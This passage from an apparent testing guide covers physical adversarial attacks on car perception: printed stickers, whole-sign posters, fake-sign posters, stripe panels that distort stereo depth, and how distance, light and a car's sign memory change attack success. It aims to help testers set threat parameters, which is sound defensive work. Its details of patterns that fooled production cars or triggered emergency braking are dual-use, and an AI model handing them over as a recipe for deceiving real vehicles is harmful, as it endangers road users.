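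Printing the patterns reduced the success rate more. The test used patterns computed for one classifier that had transferred best to the others, printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 m. The prints fooled the classifier they were computed for 78.3% of the time and the other three between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time. They were much smaller than real signs, and success fell with distance, so the result is weak evidence of how well a full-size ring would work when seen from a car.

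### Colour, reflection and placement error

An optimiser can ask for colours that a printer cannot produce. Eykholt and colleagues dealt with this by adding a non-printability score to the quantity that the optimiser minimises:

NPS = Σ over colours p̂ in the pattern of Π over printable colours p of |p̂ − p|.

For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together the distances between that colour and every printable colour. If the colour is printable, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. Colours far from every printable colour add a large penalty.

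A test can limit a sticker's colours to those the printer and ink can produce. The tester prints a colour chart on the sticker material, measures each square with a colorimeter and allows only the measured colours. Allowing only black and white vinyl is simpler and easier for another laboratory to repeat, but it gives the attacker fewer options.

Ji and colleagues limited colour in two ways. They penalised values outside 32 to 223 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, partly because printers reproduce extremes badly. They also penalised a colour difference of more than 12 between the ring and its surroundings. They calculated this difference, ΔE, in the CIE LAB system, which describes a colour by its lightness L and two hue coordinates a and b and is designed so that equal distances look roughly equally different:

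ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²).

On the scale they use, differences below 1 are invisible and differences from 10 to 49 are clearly noticeable, so a ring that people can see can still meet their threshold. The threshold also applies only to average colours, so a ring of bright and dark spots could meet it and still stand out. A requirement that uses ΔE should therefore specify the size of the area the tester measures.

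Colour measured under a lamp doesn't predict what a camera records at night. Road signs are retroreflective, which means they send light from headlights back towards the car. The usual measure is the coefficient of retroreflection, in candelas per lux per square metre. Matt white paper scatters light in all directions and can't exceed 1/π, or about 0.32, whereas white sign sheeting typically has a coefficient in the tens to hundreds. Under headlights, a white paper sticker can therefore look darker than the red sheeting around it, and a pattern of black and white squares may turn into one dark patch. Gloss, which testers can measure with a glossmeter, matters more in daylight, because a shiny sticker can reflect the sun and wash out its pattern.

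There is no obvious maximum for either property. Anyone can buy reflective tape, so a limit of "paper only" would represent only careless attackers. It makes more sense to list the permitted materials, such as matt paper, glossy vinyl and retroreflective film, and give the measured values for each. The pattern's designer also has to know which material the test will use, or the optimiser will design for the wrong surface.

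Placement error is the distance and rotation between where the design puts a sticker and where it ends up. A larger error usually weakens the attack, so without a limit, a careless tester might pass a vehicle because the stickers were crooked. Eykholt and colleagues suspect that mismatched regions contributed to the weaker result of their graffiti design. The tolerance can be based on the camera's resolution. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 5 mm on the sign is half a pixel at 10 m, and a smaller error would hardly show in the image at that distance or beyond. Real attackers also make mistakes, but they can allow for them by including small shifts among the views they optimise over. Ji and colleagues point out that a ring is easier to position because it follows the outline of the sign.

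### Posters over the whole sign

A poster that covers a sign's entire face has an area ratio of 100%, even if its pattern is faint. A 10% limit would therefore exclude the subtle poster of Eykholt and colleagues, but a limit high enough to allow that poster would also allow a picture of a different sign.

The colour difference (ΔE) from the original sign is a better threat parameter for this attack. The tester marks a grid on the sign, measures each point before and after the poster goes up, and checks that ΔE never exceeds the limit. This is like an L∞ budget, except that it applies to the physical sign and stays the same when the camera or the distance changes. The limit depends on how much fading or discoloration a road authority would tolerate before replacing the sign, and finding that out would require a survey of signs in use.

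A camera may not capture very faint patterns. Pavlitska and colleagues computed almost invisible patterns that fooled one of their networks digitally but never when printed and filmed. They suspect that faintness was part of the reason but could not explain the whole difference. The control for a poster should be an unaltered picture of the same sign, printed on the same paper with the same printer, because replacing reflective sheeting with paper may itself change the result.

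### Fake signs with nothing underneath

An appearing attack can work without a real sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe DiffSign, a method that uses a text-to-image model to make pictures that look like street art or logos to people but like a specific traffic sign to a detector. They printed these as 60 by 60 cm posters, each with an area of 0.36 m². That is 77% of the face of a 75 cm stop sign, but the percentage is meaningless here because the attack involves no sign face.

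The posters were tested on the sign recognition systems of two production cars from leading brands. They were designed to be recognised as a 5 km/h speed limit sign and, on one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" sign. The testers drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. They moved the car away between runs so that the system would not reuse its earlier detection of the sign. A person in the back seat watched the display, which showed the false sign in 97% of all runs.

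This is stronger evidence than most because it comes from black-box tests of complete commercial recognition systems. But a test counted as a success if a symbol appeared on a screen, and the experiment did not measure whether either car would brake. In a separate simulation, a fake stop sign made an automated car stop in all ten runs. Posters made with three older methods never made it stop, which Ma and colleagues attribute mainly to the shorter range at which the detector recognised them.

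The limits for a free-standing poster need to state its maximum area in square metres, its height above the road and its distance from the edge of the lane. These limits depend on where the attacker can place the poster. Ma and colleagues suggest a T-shirt, the back of a van and a billboard as carriers, which differ greatly in size. A further limit is needed to exclude a real stop sign on a post, which would otherwise be the best attack. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether they saw a real stop sign in the pictures, and 90% said yes for images of genuine signs, compared with 21% for DiffSign. A requirement could cap the share who say yes, although the result would depend on how the question is worded and who is asked.

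A plain square is a poor baseline for a fake sign, because a fake sign doesn't cover a real one and a blank poster will rarely look like a speed limit. A better control is a poster from the same image generator, made without the step that optimises it against a detector. When Ma and colleagues removed that step in digital tests, the success rate fell to 0.9% for the stop sign and 0.3% for the speed limit, so the optimisation clearly accounted for most of the attack's success in those tests.

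### Stripes that change the measured distance

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its shift between them, called the disparity. It then calculates the distance to the point as Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the baseline (the distance between the cameras) and d is the disparity.

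Repeating patterns make the matching ambiguous. As Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, explain, if a pattern repeats every s pixels, a match that is wrong by one or more whole periods looks about as good as the right one. A pattern with a period of p metres on the object repeats every s = fp/Z pixels in the image. If the software is wrong by n periods, it calculates a distance of

Z′ = fB/(d + ns) = Z · B/(B + np).

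The focal length cancels out, and the area of the pattern doesn't appear at all. For an object 10 m away and cameras 12 cm apart, an error of one period gives these distances:

| Period of the stripes | One period too few (n = −1) | One period too many (n = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 13.3 m | 8.0 m |
| 6 cm | 20 m | 6.7 m |
| 9 cm | 40 m | 5.7 m |

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns, without any machine learning, to control the depth that stereo systems estimate. On the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 m further away or 12 m closer. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used automated driving framework. They attribute the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. The formula therefore gives the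 candidate distances, and the camera and its software determine which one the system estimates.

The period of a repeating pattern may not be enough to describe the attack. Xing and colleagues found that plain repetition in a small patch had almost no effect on a modern stereo network, which estimated 7.1 m for a patch 7 m away. Adding regular horizontal and vertical gaps between the repeated blocks raised the estimate to 14.1 m. Their method, *DepthVanish*, optimises the gaps and the texture together, and a printed patch of 0.89 by 1.26 m disrupted a commercial depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise identifies repetition, dense gaps and sharp edges as the features that matter. These results suggest that a test should vary the width of the gaps as well as the period. They don't contradict the results of Bhupathiraju and colleagues,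 who used other patterns and mostly other systems.

For stereo cameras, a requirement should therefore specify the period in centimetres, the gap width, the orientation of the stripes and the overall size of the panel. The period needs a minimum as well as a maximum, because a longer period does not always make the attack stronger, and a car that copes with 9 cm stripes may fail with 6 cm ones. Both limits depend on the camera. Stripes need at least two pixels per period to be visible, which means 5 cm at 25 m with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Once the period reaches the baseline, an error that reduces the disparity by one period leaves it at zero or below, which the software cannot convert into a finite distance. The tester should step through the periods between these limits and compare each result with a panel of the same size that carries a random, non-repeating texture.

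## Viewing distance, angle and daylight

As a car approaches a sticker, the sticker's image in the camera may grow from 3 pixels to 17 in a few seconds. The light on the sticker can change just as much between a sunny street and a shaded one. To set a range for distance, angle and light, the tester has to know what the camera records under each condition.

### Pixels on target

A camera's focal length in pixels, f, follows from the image width W and the horizontal field of view φ:

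f = (W/2) / tan(φ/2).

For an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60° field of view, f = 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. By similar triangles, an object w metres wide at a distance of Z metres forms an image f·w/Z pixels wide. Turning the object by an angle θ reduces its apparent width to w·cos θ, so the number of pixels on target is

n = f · w · cos θ / Z.

| Distance | 75 cm sign | 10 cm sticker | Width covered by one pixel |
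|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 125 pixels | 16.6 pixels | 0.6 cm |
| 30 m | 42 pixels | 5.5 pixels | 1.8 cm |
| 50 m | 25 pixels | 3.3 pixels | 3.0 cm |

The table is for a sign seen head-on. At 60° the sign is half as wide in the image but just as tall. The formula holds near the middle of the image. Towards the edge, an ordinary lens stretches objects, so a roadside sign that faces squarely back along the road keeps its full width of f·w/Z, where Z is the distance along the road. Turning a sign in front of the camera is therefore not quite the same as driving past it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, object to such tests because cars don't drive straight at signs. They put their sign at the roadside and filmed it along the direction of travel.

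The calculation has to use the value of f at the network's input. If the software shrinks the image from 1,920 to 640 pixels across, f drops to 554, and the 10 cm sticker at 50 m spans about one pixel.

### Why fine patterns fade

At 50 m, one pixel covers 3 cm of the sign, so it averages a pattern of 1 cm black and white squares into an even grey. A square has to be at least Z/(f·cos θ) wide to fill one pixel, and about twice that to keep its full contrast, because its edges rarely line up with the pixel grid. At 30 m, these widths are 1.8 cm and 3.6 cm.

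Stickers therefore have a smallest useful size, which depends on the greatest distance at which the attack has to work. The same reasoning suggests that a sticker limit should require each piece to be wide enough to span one pixel at the distance where the vehicle must react. Smaller pieces still tint the sign, but a colour-difference limit describes a tint better than an area limit does.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, an early version of Eykholt and colleagues' paper, reports that in their stop-sign tests the white of the stickers mixed with neighbouring colours at large angles and distances. They made all the stickers larger than the optimiser had specified and cut the white ones from photo paper, which reflects more light than ordinary paper. A tester should therefore measure the area of the stickers on the sign rather than rely on the digital design.

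### Equivalent laboratory distance

Many experiments use small prints at short range. A print and a real sign span the same number of pixels when

Z_road = Z_lab · (w_road / w_lab) · (f_road / f_lab).

Ji and colleagues photographed A4 prints from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m. If a printed sign fills the 21 cm width of the paper, a 75 cm sign would appear the same size to the same camera at 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4 m. Their phone took pictures 3,072 pixels wide. If its focal length was 3,000 pixels, the equivalent distances for the car camera, which has a focal length of 1,663 pixels, are 1, 2 and 3 m. A car at 48 km/h covers 3 m in less than a quarter of a second, so these results are little evidence of whether it would stop.

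The conversion only matches pixel counts, and several other things differ:

- **Focus.** A camera focused far away blurs nearby objects by about the width of its aperture, measured on the object. With a 3 mm aperture, the blur on an A4 print corresponds to 11 mm on a full-size sign.
- **Lens.** A print in the middle of the picture gets the sharpest part of the lens, while a roadside sign moves towards the edge as the car approaches.
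- **Air.** Fog reduces contrast by a factor of about exp(−3.9·Z/V), where V is the visibility. With 200 m visibility, 38% of the contrast remains at 50 m and 98% at 1 m.
- **Motion blur.** At 48 km/h and an exposure of 10 ms, a sign 3 m to the side of the camera moves by about 7 pixels in the image at 10 m and less than 1 pixel at 30 m. A print on a laboratory wall doesn't move at all.

A small print is good enough for choosing between patterns, but the final test needs a full-size sign at the real distance.

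### The 2017 dispute

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in viewing distance and angle would protect cars without any special defence. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool the detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. With one of their three methods, YOLO detected the altered prints 45% as often as clean prints at 0.5 m, but 96% as often at 1.5 m. They also stuck larger prints on a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one case YOLO mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames, but it otherwise detected the altered prints about as well as the clean ones. The researchers reasoned that a majority vote over successive frames would be enough to find the sign.

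However, they had computed each pattern for a single image. Within days, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) showed that enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 was enough for the classifier to recognise the cat again. A pattern optimised over many random scales, rotations and shifts kept working under all of them. Athalye and colleagues developed this way of optimising patterns into expectation over transformation. The experiment refuted the general argument, but it used a classifier and pictures of a cat, so it did not show that anyone could fool a detector on the road. Nicolas Papernot, another researcher in the field, similarly told Quartz that a more sophisticated attacker would design the pattern for several angles.

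The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, published the same month, worked on a real sign from 5 to 40 feet. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same pictures and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that cropping each picture to the sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box is rarely exact, so a pattern also has to work when it shifts within the box. This is a sound objection to treating the 2017 success rates as results for a vehicle. But the stickers were designed for different networks, so the experiment didn't show how a detector would perform against a pattern made for it.

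In December 2017, the Illinois group (Lu, Sibai and Fabry) published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which optimised patterns against Faster R-CNN using frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. All three patterns fooled the detector when added digitally to new videos. When the patterns were printed full size and put on a real sign, the two milder ones fooled the detector only occasionally, while the third, which changed the sign drastically, succeeded more often. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and angles.

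More recent work supports a narrower version of the original argument. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four production cars, starting about 50 m from the sign. In 28 of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign type, the attack never worked. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from one of the cars in all three runs, so a pattern can keep working through a whole approach. The failures may be due more to the patterns being made for other models than to distance.

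Distance still weakens many attacks. In the small-scale tests that D'Urso and colleagues published in 2026, the large optimised patterns lowered the detector's score by about 0.3 at 0.38 m, but by 0.04 to 0.15 at 0.45 m, where the sign spans 16% fewer pixels. As of 2026, changing the view reliably defeats patterns made for one view, but testers cannot assume it also defeats patterns made for many views.

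### Light on the sign

Illuminance on a sign comes from the sun and the sky:

E = E_sun · cos i + E_sky,

where i is the angle between the sun's direction and the direction the sign faces. Suppose the sun gives 80,000 lux on a surface facing it and the sky adds 10,000. A sign facing 30° away from the sun then gets about 79,000 lux, one facing 80° away gets 24,000, and one with the sun behind it gets 10,000. All three could stand at the same junction at the same time. The tester should therefore hold the light meter flat against the sign, facing outwards, and record the sun's height and direction. The sun moves 15° an hour, so a long session can change the test.

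Shadows and glare need their own entries in the test description. A branch can leave half the sign in sun and half in shade. A low sun behind the sign darkens its face and may cause flare in the camera lens.

#### How exposure turns lux into pixel values

Before any further image processing, a pixel's value is roughly

p = k · ρ · E · t · g,

where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, t the exposure time, g the electronic gain and k a constant for the lens and sensor. Automatic exposure adjusts t and g until the average pixel value reaches a target. If the light doubles everywhere, the camera halves t·g and the pixel values stay the same. What matters is how brightly lit the sign is compared with its surroundings.

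For example, a camera might target an average image brightness of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a street that reflects 20% of the light on average. A white sticker reflects 80%, the red of the sign reflects 10%, and the sign is too small to affect the average.

| Lighting | White sticker | Red of the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and street equally lit | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Sign in shade, with a fifth of the street's light | 0.14 | 0.02 |
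| Sign in sun, with five times the street's light | 1 (overexposed) | 0.45 |

In the first two cases, the white is eight times as bright as the red. In the third, it is just over twice as bright, so the same sticker has much less contrast. Many car cameras combine a short and a long exposure to reduce this loss of contrast, which is a good reason to test with the vehicle's own camera. A requirement should specify the illuminance on the sign and on the road around it, and the tester should log exposure time and gain for every frame.

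Berghoff and colleagues found a similar difference when they digitally changed the brightness of sign photographs. When they brightened or darkened the whole image, their two classifiers withstood every change they tried on 93.9% and 96.6% of the images. When some parts could get brighter and others darker, these figures fell to 37.4% and 56.1%. The second test allows far more possible changes, so part of the drop is expected, but the result suggests that patchy light is harder for classifiers than bright or dim light. Combining conditions usually made things worse too. One classifier withstood shifts on 94.7% of images and rescaling on 93.0%, but both together on only 85.5%. Testing distance and light separately could miss such failures.

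In dim light, the camera first lengthens the exposure, which adds motion blur, and then raises the gain, which adds noise. Blur and noise tend to hide fine patterns, but they also make the sign harder to recognise. After dark, the car's headlights light the sign with illuminance E = I/Z², where I is the lamp's intensity towards the sign and Z is the distance between them. At 1,000 candelas, the sign gets 0.4 lux at 50 m and 1.6 lux at 25 m. Because illuminance changes as the car approaches, the requirement should specify the headlights, the beam setting and any street lighting instead of a fixed lux range. It should count any light an attacker adds as part of the attack budget.

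#### What studies have measured

Few of these studies report measured light levels. Wang, Xie and colleagues kept the ambient light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux by testing on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm. That range is narrow enough for another team to reproduce, but it covers only one kind of weather. No study seems to have varied illuminance in measured steps with the same sticker. Eykholt and colleagues (2017) and D'Urso and colleagues (2026) both left lighting to future work. There is therefore not yet good evidence that testing at one light level is enough, or for predicting which level is worst.

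### Setting the range

The vehicle has to recognise a stop sign while it can still stop. With a planned deceleration a in place of the road friction that Vassilev and colleagues used, a vehicle with a speed of v metres per second and a reaction time t needs

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

The reaction time includes the frames the software needs to confirm the sign and the time the brakes take to respond. The table uses a reaction time of one second, with hard braking at 7 m/s² and gentle braking at 3 m/s². The pixel counts are for the 75 cm sign and the 1,663-pixel camera.

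| Speed | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 20 m (63 pixels) | 32 m (39 pixels) |
| 48 km/h | 26 m (48 pixels) | 43 m (29 pixels) |
| 80 km/h | 58 m (22 pixels) | 105 m (12 pixels) |

The tester takes the highest speed and the worst road surface from the operational design domain, and the reaction time and planned deceleration from the manufacturer. If the stop line is before the sign, the tester adds the distance between them to the stopping distance. The result is the point by which the vehicle must have recognised the sign.

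The test has to start at the distance where the vehicle first detects an unaltered sign, because some cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. It can stop at the distance where recognition comes too late to help. In the drive-by videos of Eykholt and colleagues, the classifier identified the altered sign correctly from less than about 5 feet away, which would be too close to help a car at normal speed.

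Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed their sign from 45 m down to 4 m, where the stop line leaves the camera's view. They chose 45 m as the shortest braking distance for speeds above 50 mph (80 km/h), although their simulated car drove at no more than 35 mph. At 35 mph, a car with a one-second reaction time and gentle braking needs about 56 m to stop, so 45 m is enough for an emergency stop but not for a comfortable one.

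The road layout determines the range of angles. A sign 4 m to the side of the camera is about 5° off the direction of travel at 43 m, 9° at 26 m and 22° at 10 m. From a lane further away, with the sign 10 m to the side, the angle at 26 m is 21°. The tester should add a few degrees for signs that were installed crooked or turned by a collision. Eykholt and colleagues tested 60° only at 5 feet, which hardly matters for stopping. The design domain also determines which light levels to test, because it specifies whether the function has to work at dawn, at dusk and after dark.

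### Searching for the worst distance

Testing only at the nearest distance can miss a sticker's strongest effect. The sticker spans the most pixels there, but the sign is also clearest, and each pattern works best at the scales its designer optimised for. In July 2017 Lu and colleagues noted that a pattern is most effective at some particular distance, which need not be the nearest. With one set of coarse patterns, YOLO detected altered prints 70% as often as clean ones at 0.5 m but only 23% as often at 1.5 m.

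Their December experiment is a full-size example. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN detected the most drastic print, with the figure for a clean sign in brackets. They made a darker and a brighter version of the print.

| Print and background | Far | Medium | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark print, trees | 0% (100%) | 29% (100%) | 73% (100%) |
| Bright print, trees | 0% (65%) | 9% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
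| Dark print, sky | 52% (74%) | 23% (100%) | 96% (100%) |
| Bright print, sky | 0% (0%) | 0% (15%) | 92% (75%) |

Against the sky, the dark print worked best at medium distance. A test from close up would have shown almost no effect. The bright print against the sky was never detected from far away, but neither was the clean sign, so that result is no evidence of an attack. The clean sign was also smaller, 20 inches wide compared with 30, so it spanned only two thirds as many pixels at each distance. A fair control would be the same size as the altered sign. Each group has only 7 to 28 frames, but the difference between 23% and 96% is too large to be explained by chance alone.

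The success rate of newer attacks also varies irregularly with distance. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that one attack worked in 89% of frames within 5 m, 3% between 15 and 20 m, and 75% between 25 and 30 m.

A practical search changes the distance by the same ratio at each step, because the number of pixels on the target depends on 1/Z. Going from 45 m to 10 m in steps of about 10% takes 17 distances, spaced 4 m apart at the far end and 1 m at the near end. At each distance, the tester compares the altered sign with a clean sign under the same light, then adds finer steps around the largest difference. The worst of 17 noisy measurements will look worse than it is, so the tester should measure again at that distance and report the new result. The tester has to repeat the whole search at each of the main light levels, since the worst distance in full sun may not be the worst at dusk.

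## Vehicle motion and the length of the approach

At 30 mph, a car covers 30 m in 2.2 seconds, and a camera recording 20 frames a second captures a roadside sign about 45 times in that distance. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of those frames, the detector still finds it in four or five. Whether the car stops depends on when these detections happen and how long the software keeps them, which a per-frame success rate doesn't measure.

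Wang, Xie and colleagues give an example in which an attack never works in one stretch of road and always works in another, so its average success rate is 50%. If the car remembers every sign it has detected, a hiding attack with these rates always fails, because the car detects the real sign in the stretch where the attack doesn't work. An appearing attack with the same rates always succeeds, because the car detects the fake sign in the stretch where the attack works.

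### Three published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. For each type of sign, the researchers printed six patterns, using three published hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), each computed for two substitute models (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN). They tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern three times.

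The researchers drove at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park they used, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. They judged success by what the car displayed when a driver would need the information. A stop sign had to appear on the display before the car passed it, and a speed limit had to appear as the car passed its sign. The display met these criteria in every run with clean signs.

The two combinations that worked were RP2 computed for Faster R-CNN and SIB computed for YOLOv5, both against the stop sign on the car that recognised both types of sign. That car still recognised the speed limit sign under all six patterns.

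The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when patterns were tried on models they weren't made for. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its developers had also fooled a production car with it, but it failed on all four cars here. A result from one car is therefore poor evidence about another car, or even about another sign on the same car, so a test has to cover each combination of car and sign that the requirement mentions. These were also black-box tests, so a manufacturer that can compute patterns for its own model should expect to find stronger ones.

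### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues then tested whether the cars keep signs in memory. They parked the car, displayed a clean sign for one or three seconds, hid it, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every trial, even when it was visible for one second and the car then waited for 60. The stop symbol disappeared, or the speed limit appeared, as the car passed the sign's former position, so the software had evidently stored the sign's location as well as its type. The fourth car no longer had its stop sign in memory after 20 seconds. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object for at most about three seconds after last detecting it.

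The researchers suspect that this memory is a major reason the hiding attacks failed, but their results support this only weakly. The car without the memory resisted all six patterns, and the only car that any attack fooled has it. The patterns may instead have failed because they don't work on the cars' models. Still, a car with such a memory needs to detect a sign only once.

### From a rate per frame to a rate per approach

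Let d be the distance over which the car can detect a clean sign, v its speed, and t the shortest detection time after which it remembers the sign. The car covers v·t metres in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v·t)

memory segments. Testers usually measure success in n equal distance bands, with a per-frame rate of fᵢ in band i, so each band contains m/n memory segments.

A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, because the car remembers the sign after a single failure. If the segments are independent, their probabilities multiply:

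S_hiding = Π fᵢ^(m/n).

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so

S_appearing = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n).

If an attack succeeds in each of an approach's m segments independently and at the same rate f, a hiding attack, which must succeed in every segment, succeeds over the whole approach with probability f^m. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one segment, so its probability is 1 − (1 − f)^m. With five segments and a rate of 50%, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in 97%.

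With a range of 30 m, a speed of 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and a memory time of 0.5 s, each segment is 6.7 m long and the approach contains about 4.5 segments. A hiding attack that succeeds in 90% of segments hides the sign for the whole approach about 62% of the time. An appearing attack that succeeds in 20% of segments works at least once during the approach about 63% of the time. The table shows how these results change with speed.

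| Speed | Segments in 30 m | Hiding, 90% per segment | Appearing, 20% per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 26.8 | 6% | 99.7% |
| 25 mph | 5.4 | 57% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 4.5 | 62% | 63% |
| 35 mph | 3.8 | 67% | 58% |

If the formulas are roughly right, a test at car-park speed makes hiding attacks look much weaker than they would be on the road and makes appearing attacks look stronger. At 5 mph, the four production cars had about six times as many chances to detect each sign as they would have had at 30 mph, yet two of the attacks still succeeded.

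Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formulas to outdoor measurements with printed patterns to recalculate the success of published attacks. They averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack on a stop sign | Average per frame | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, hiding, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
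| All three, hiding, on six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |
| SIB, appearing, white-box | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, appearing, on six other models | 31.7% | 64.2% |

SIB is better at hiding signs than at faking them when judged per frame, but worse when judged over a whole approach. Measuring success over a whole approach also changes which improvements to an attack matter. One design, which nests a short-range pattern inside a long-range one, raised the per-frame success rate of an appearing attack from 67.6% to 82.8%, but the attack already succeeded 98.2% of the time over a whole approach without it.

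The result depends heavily on the memory time, but the averages don't reflect this. Putting the RP2 rates into the formula at 30 mph gives about 15% for a memory time of one second, 2% for half a second and practically zero for a fifth of a second. The memory test showed only that one second is enough, so the true memory time for those cars could be anywhere below one second.

The fall from 56.8% to 6.6% also overstates the correction. The 2023 study by Wang, Luo and colleagues reports the same RP2 rates and also measures how often the detector, YOLOv2, found a clean sign. YOLOv2 never found the clean sign beyond 20 m, so the attack's near-perfect rates between 20 and 30 m are not evidence that it worked. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign slightly more often than the altered one, so the attack had a visible effect only within 10 m. Without the two furthest bands, the per-frame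 average is 35%. The whole-approach figure hardly changes because it is a product, and multiplying by a rate of almost 100% makes almost no difference, which is one advantage of a product over an average.

### Are the segments independent?

Neighbouring segments share the same print, light and camera, so an attack that works in one is probably more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case where every segment of an approach has the same outcome, the hiding attack in the example would succeed in 90% of approaches instead of 62%, and the appearing attack in 20% instead of 63%. This dependence therefore makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and appearing attacks less likely.

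The car tests don't show whether the attack's success in one segment depends on its success in the others. All three runs agreed in each of the 30 combinations, which could result from strong dependence or from independent segments with success rates close to 0% or 100%. Three runs per combination are too few to tell which. A better check would be to drive the same approach many times, record the segments in which the attack succeeds, and compare the share of runs where it succeeds in every segment with the product of the segment success rates.

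A second assumption, which may matter more, is that the attack's chance of succeeding for a whole segment equals its average per-frame success rate. At 20 frames a second, a half-second segment contains ten frames. If one detected frame is enough for the car to remember the sign, and frames are independent, an attack with a 90% per-frame rate succeeds for a whole segment only 35% of the time and for a whole 30 m approach about 1% of the time. If the car needs ten detections in a row, the same attack almost always succeeds. The 62% lies between these extremes because the formula assumes that all frames in a segment have the same outcome and that different segments are independent.

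The formulas are therefore useful for choosing which attacks to try on a vehicle and at which speeds. They can't replace driving the approach, because the result depends heavily on the car's rule for storing a sign in memory, which manufacturers don't publish.

### Tracking, and tests of the whole driving system

Even without a long-term memory, driving software smooths over missed detections. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain that a tracker starts following an object after H consecutive detections and drops it after R consecutive frames without one. For a camera taking 30 frames a second, a common recommendation is to set H to 6 and R to 60. To erase a tracked stop sign at those settings, an attacker has to hide it for two seconds without a break, during which a car at 30 mph covers 27 m. Jia and colleagues calculated that this requires a per-frame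 success rate of more than 98%, which no attack had achieved at the time.

They also found a shorter attack, which erases the detector's box around an object and creates another slightly to the side, so the tracker registers the object as moving away. On 20 recorded driving clips, the attack needed two or three successful frames on average. The tracker then followed a false track for up to R frames while the real object went untracked for H frames. Although these were digital attacks on recorded video, they show that a long minimum duration is a safe assumption for attacks that erase objects but not for those that shift them.

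Wang, Luo and colleagues were the first to measure whether published hiding attacks make an automated car run a stop sign. They used a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's reactions determine what it encounters next. They measured how often four detectors found the printed signs in each distance band of their roadside videos, and fed these rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, but the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs per setting. The SIB attack, for example, hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 53.1% of frames overall, but YOLOv3 found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

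Earlier attacks were optimised for the wrong distances because they sampled all sign sizes equally, including those at which the car is already too close to stop. A car at constant speed spends time near each size in proportion to 1/s², where s is the sign's width in pixels, so most frames show a small sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled sizes in that proportion, and only between the distance at which the detector first finds the sign and the braking distance. With both changes, the share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

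They made the same changes to an attack that uses printed T-shirts to hide pedestrians. The published version of that attack caused collisions even without these changes, so the harmless results for stop signs don't carry over to other objects. The table shows how strongly the results depend on speed.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, redesigned, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | not counted |
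| Stop sign, redesigned, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Pedestrian, as published, YOLOv3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Pedestrian, as published, YOLOv5 | 0% | 10% | 60% |

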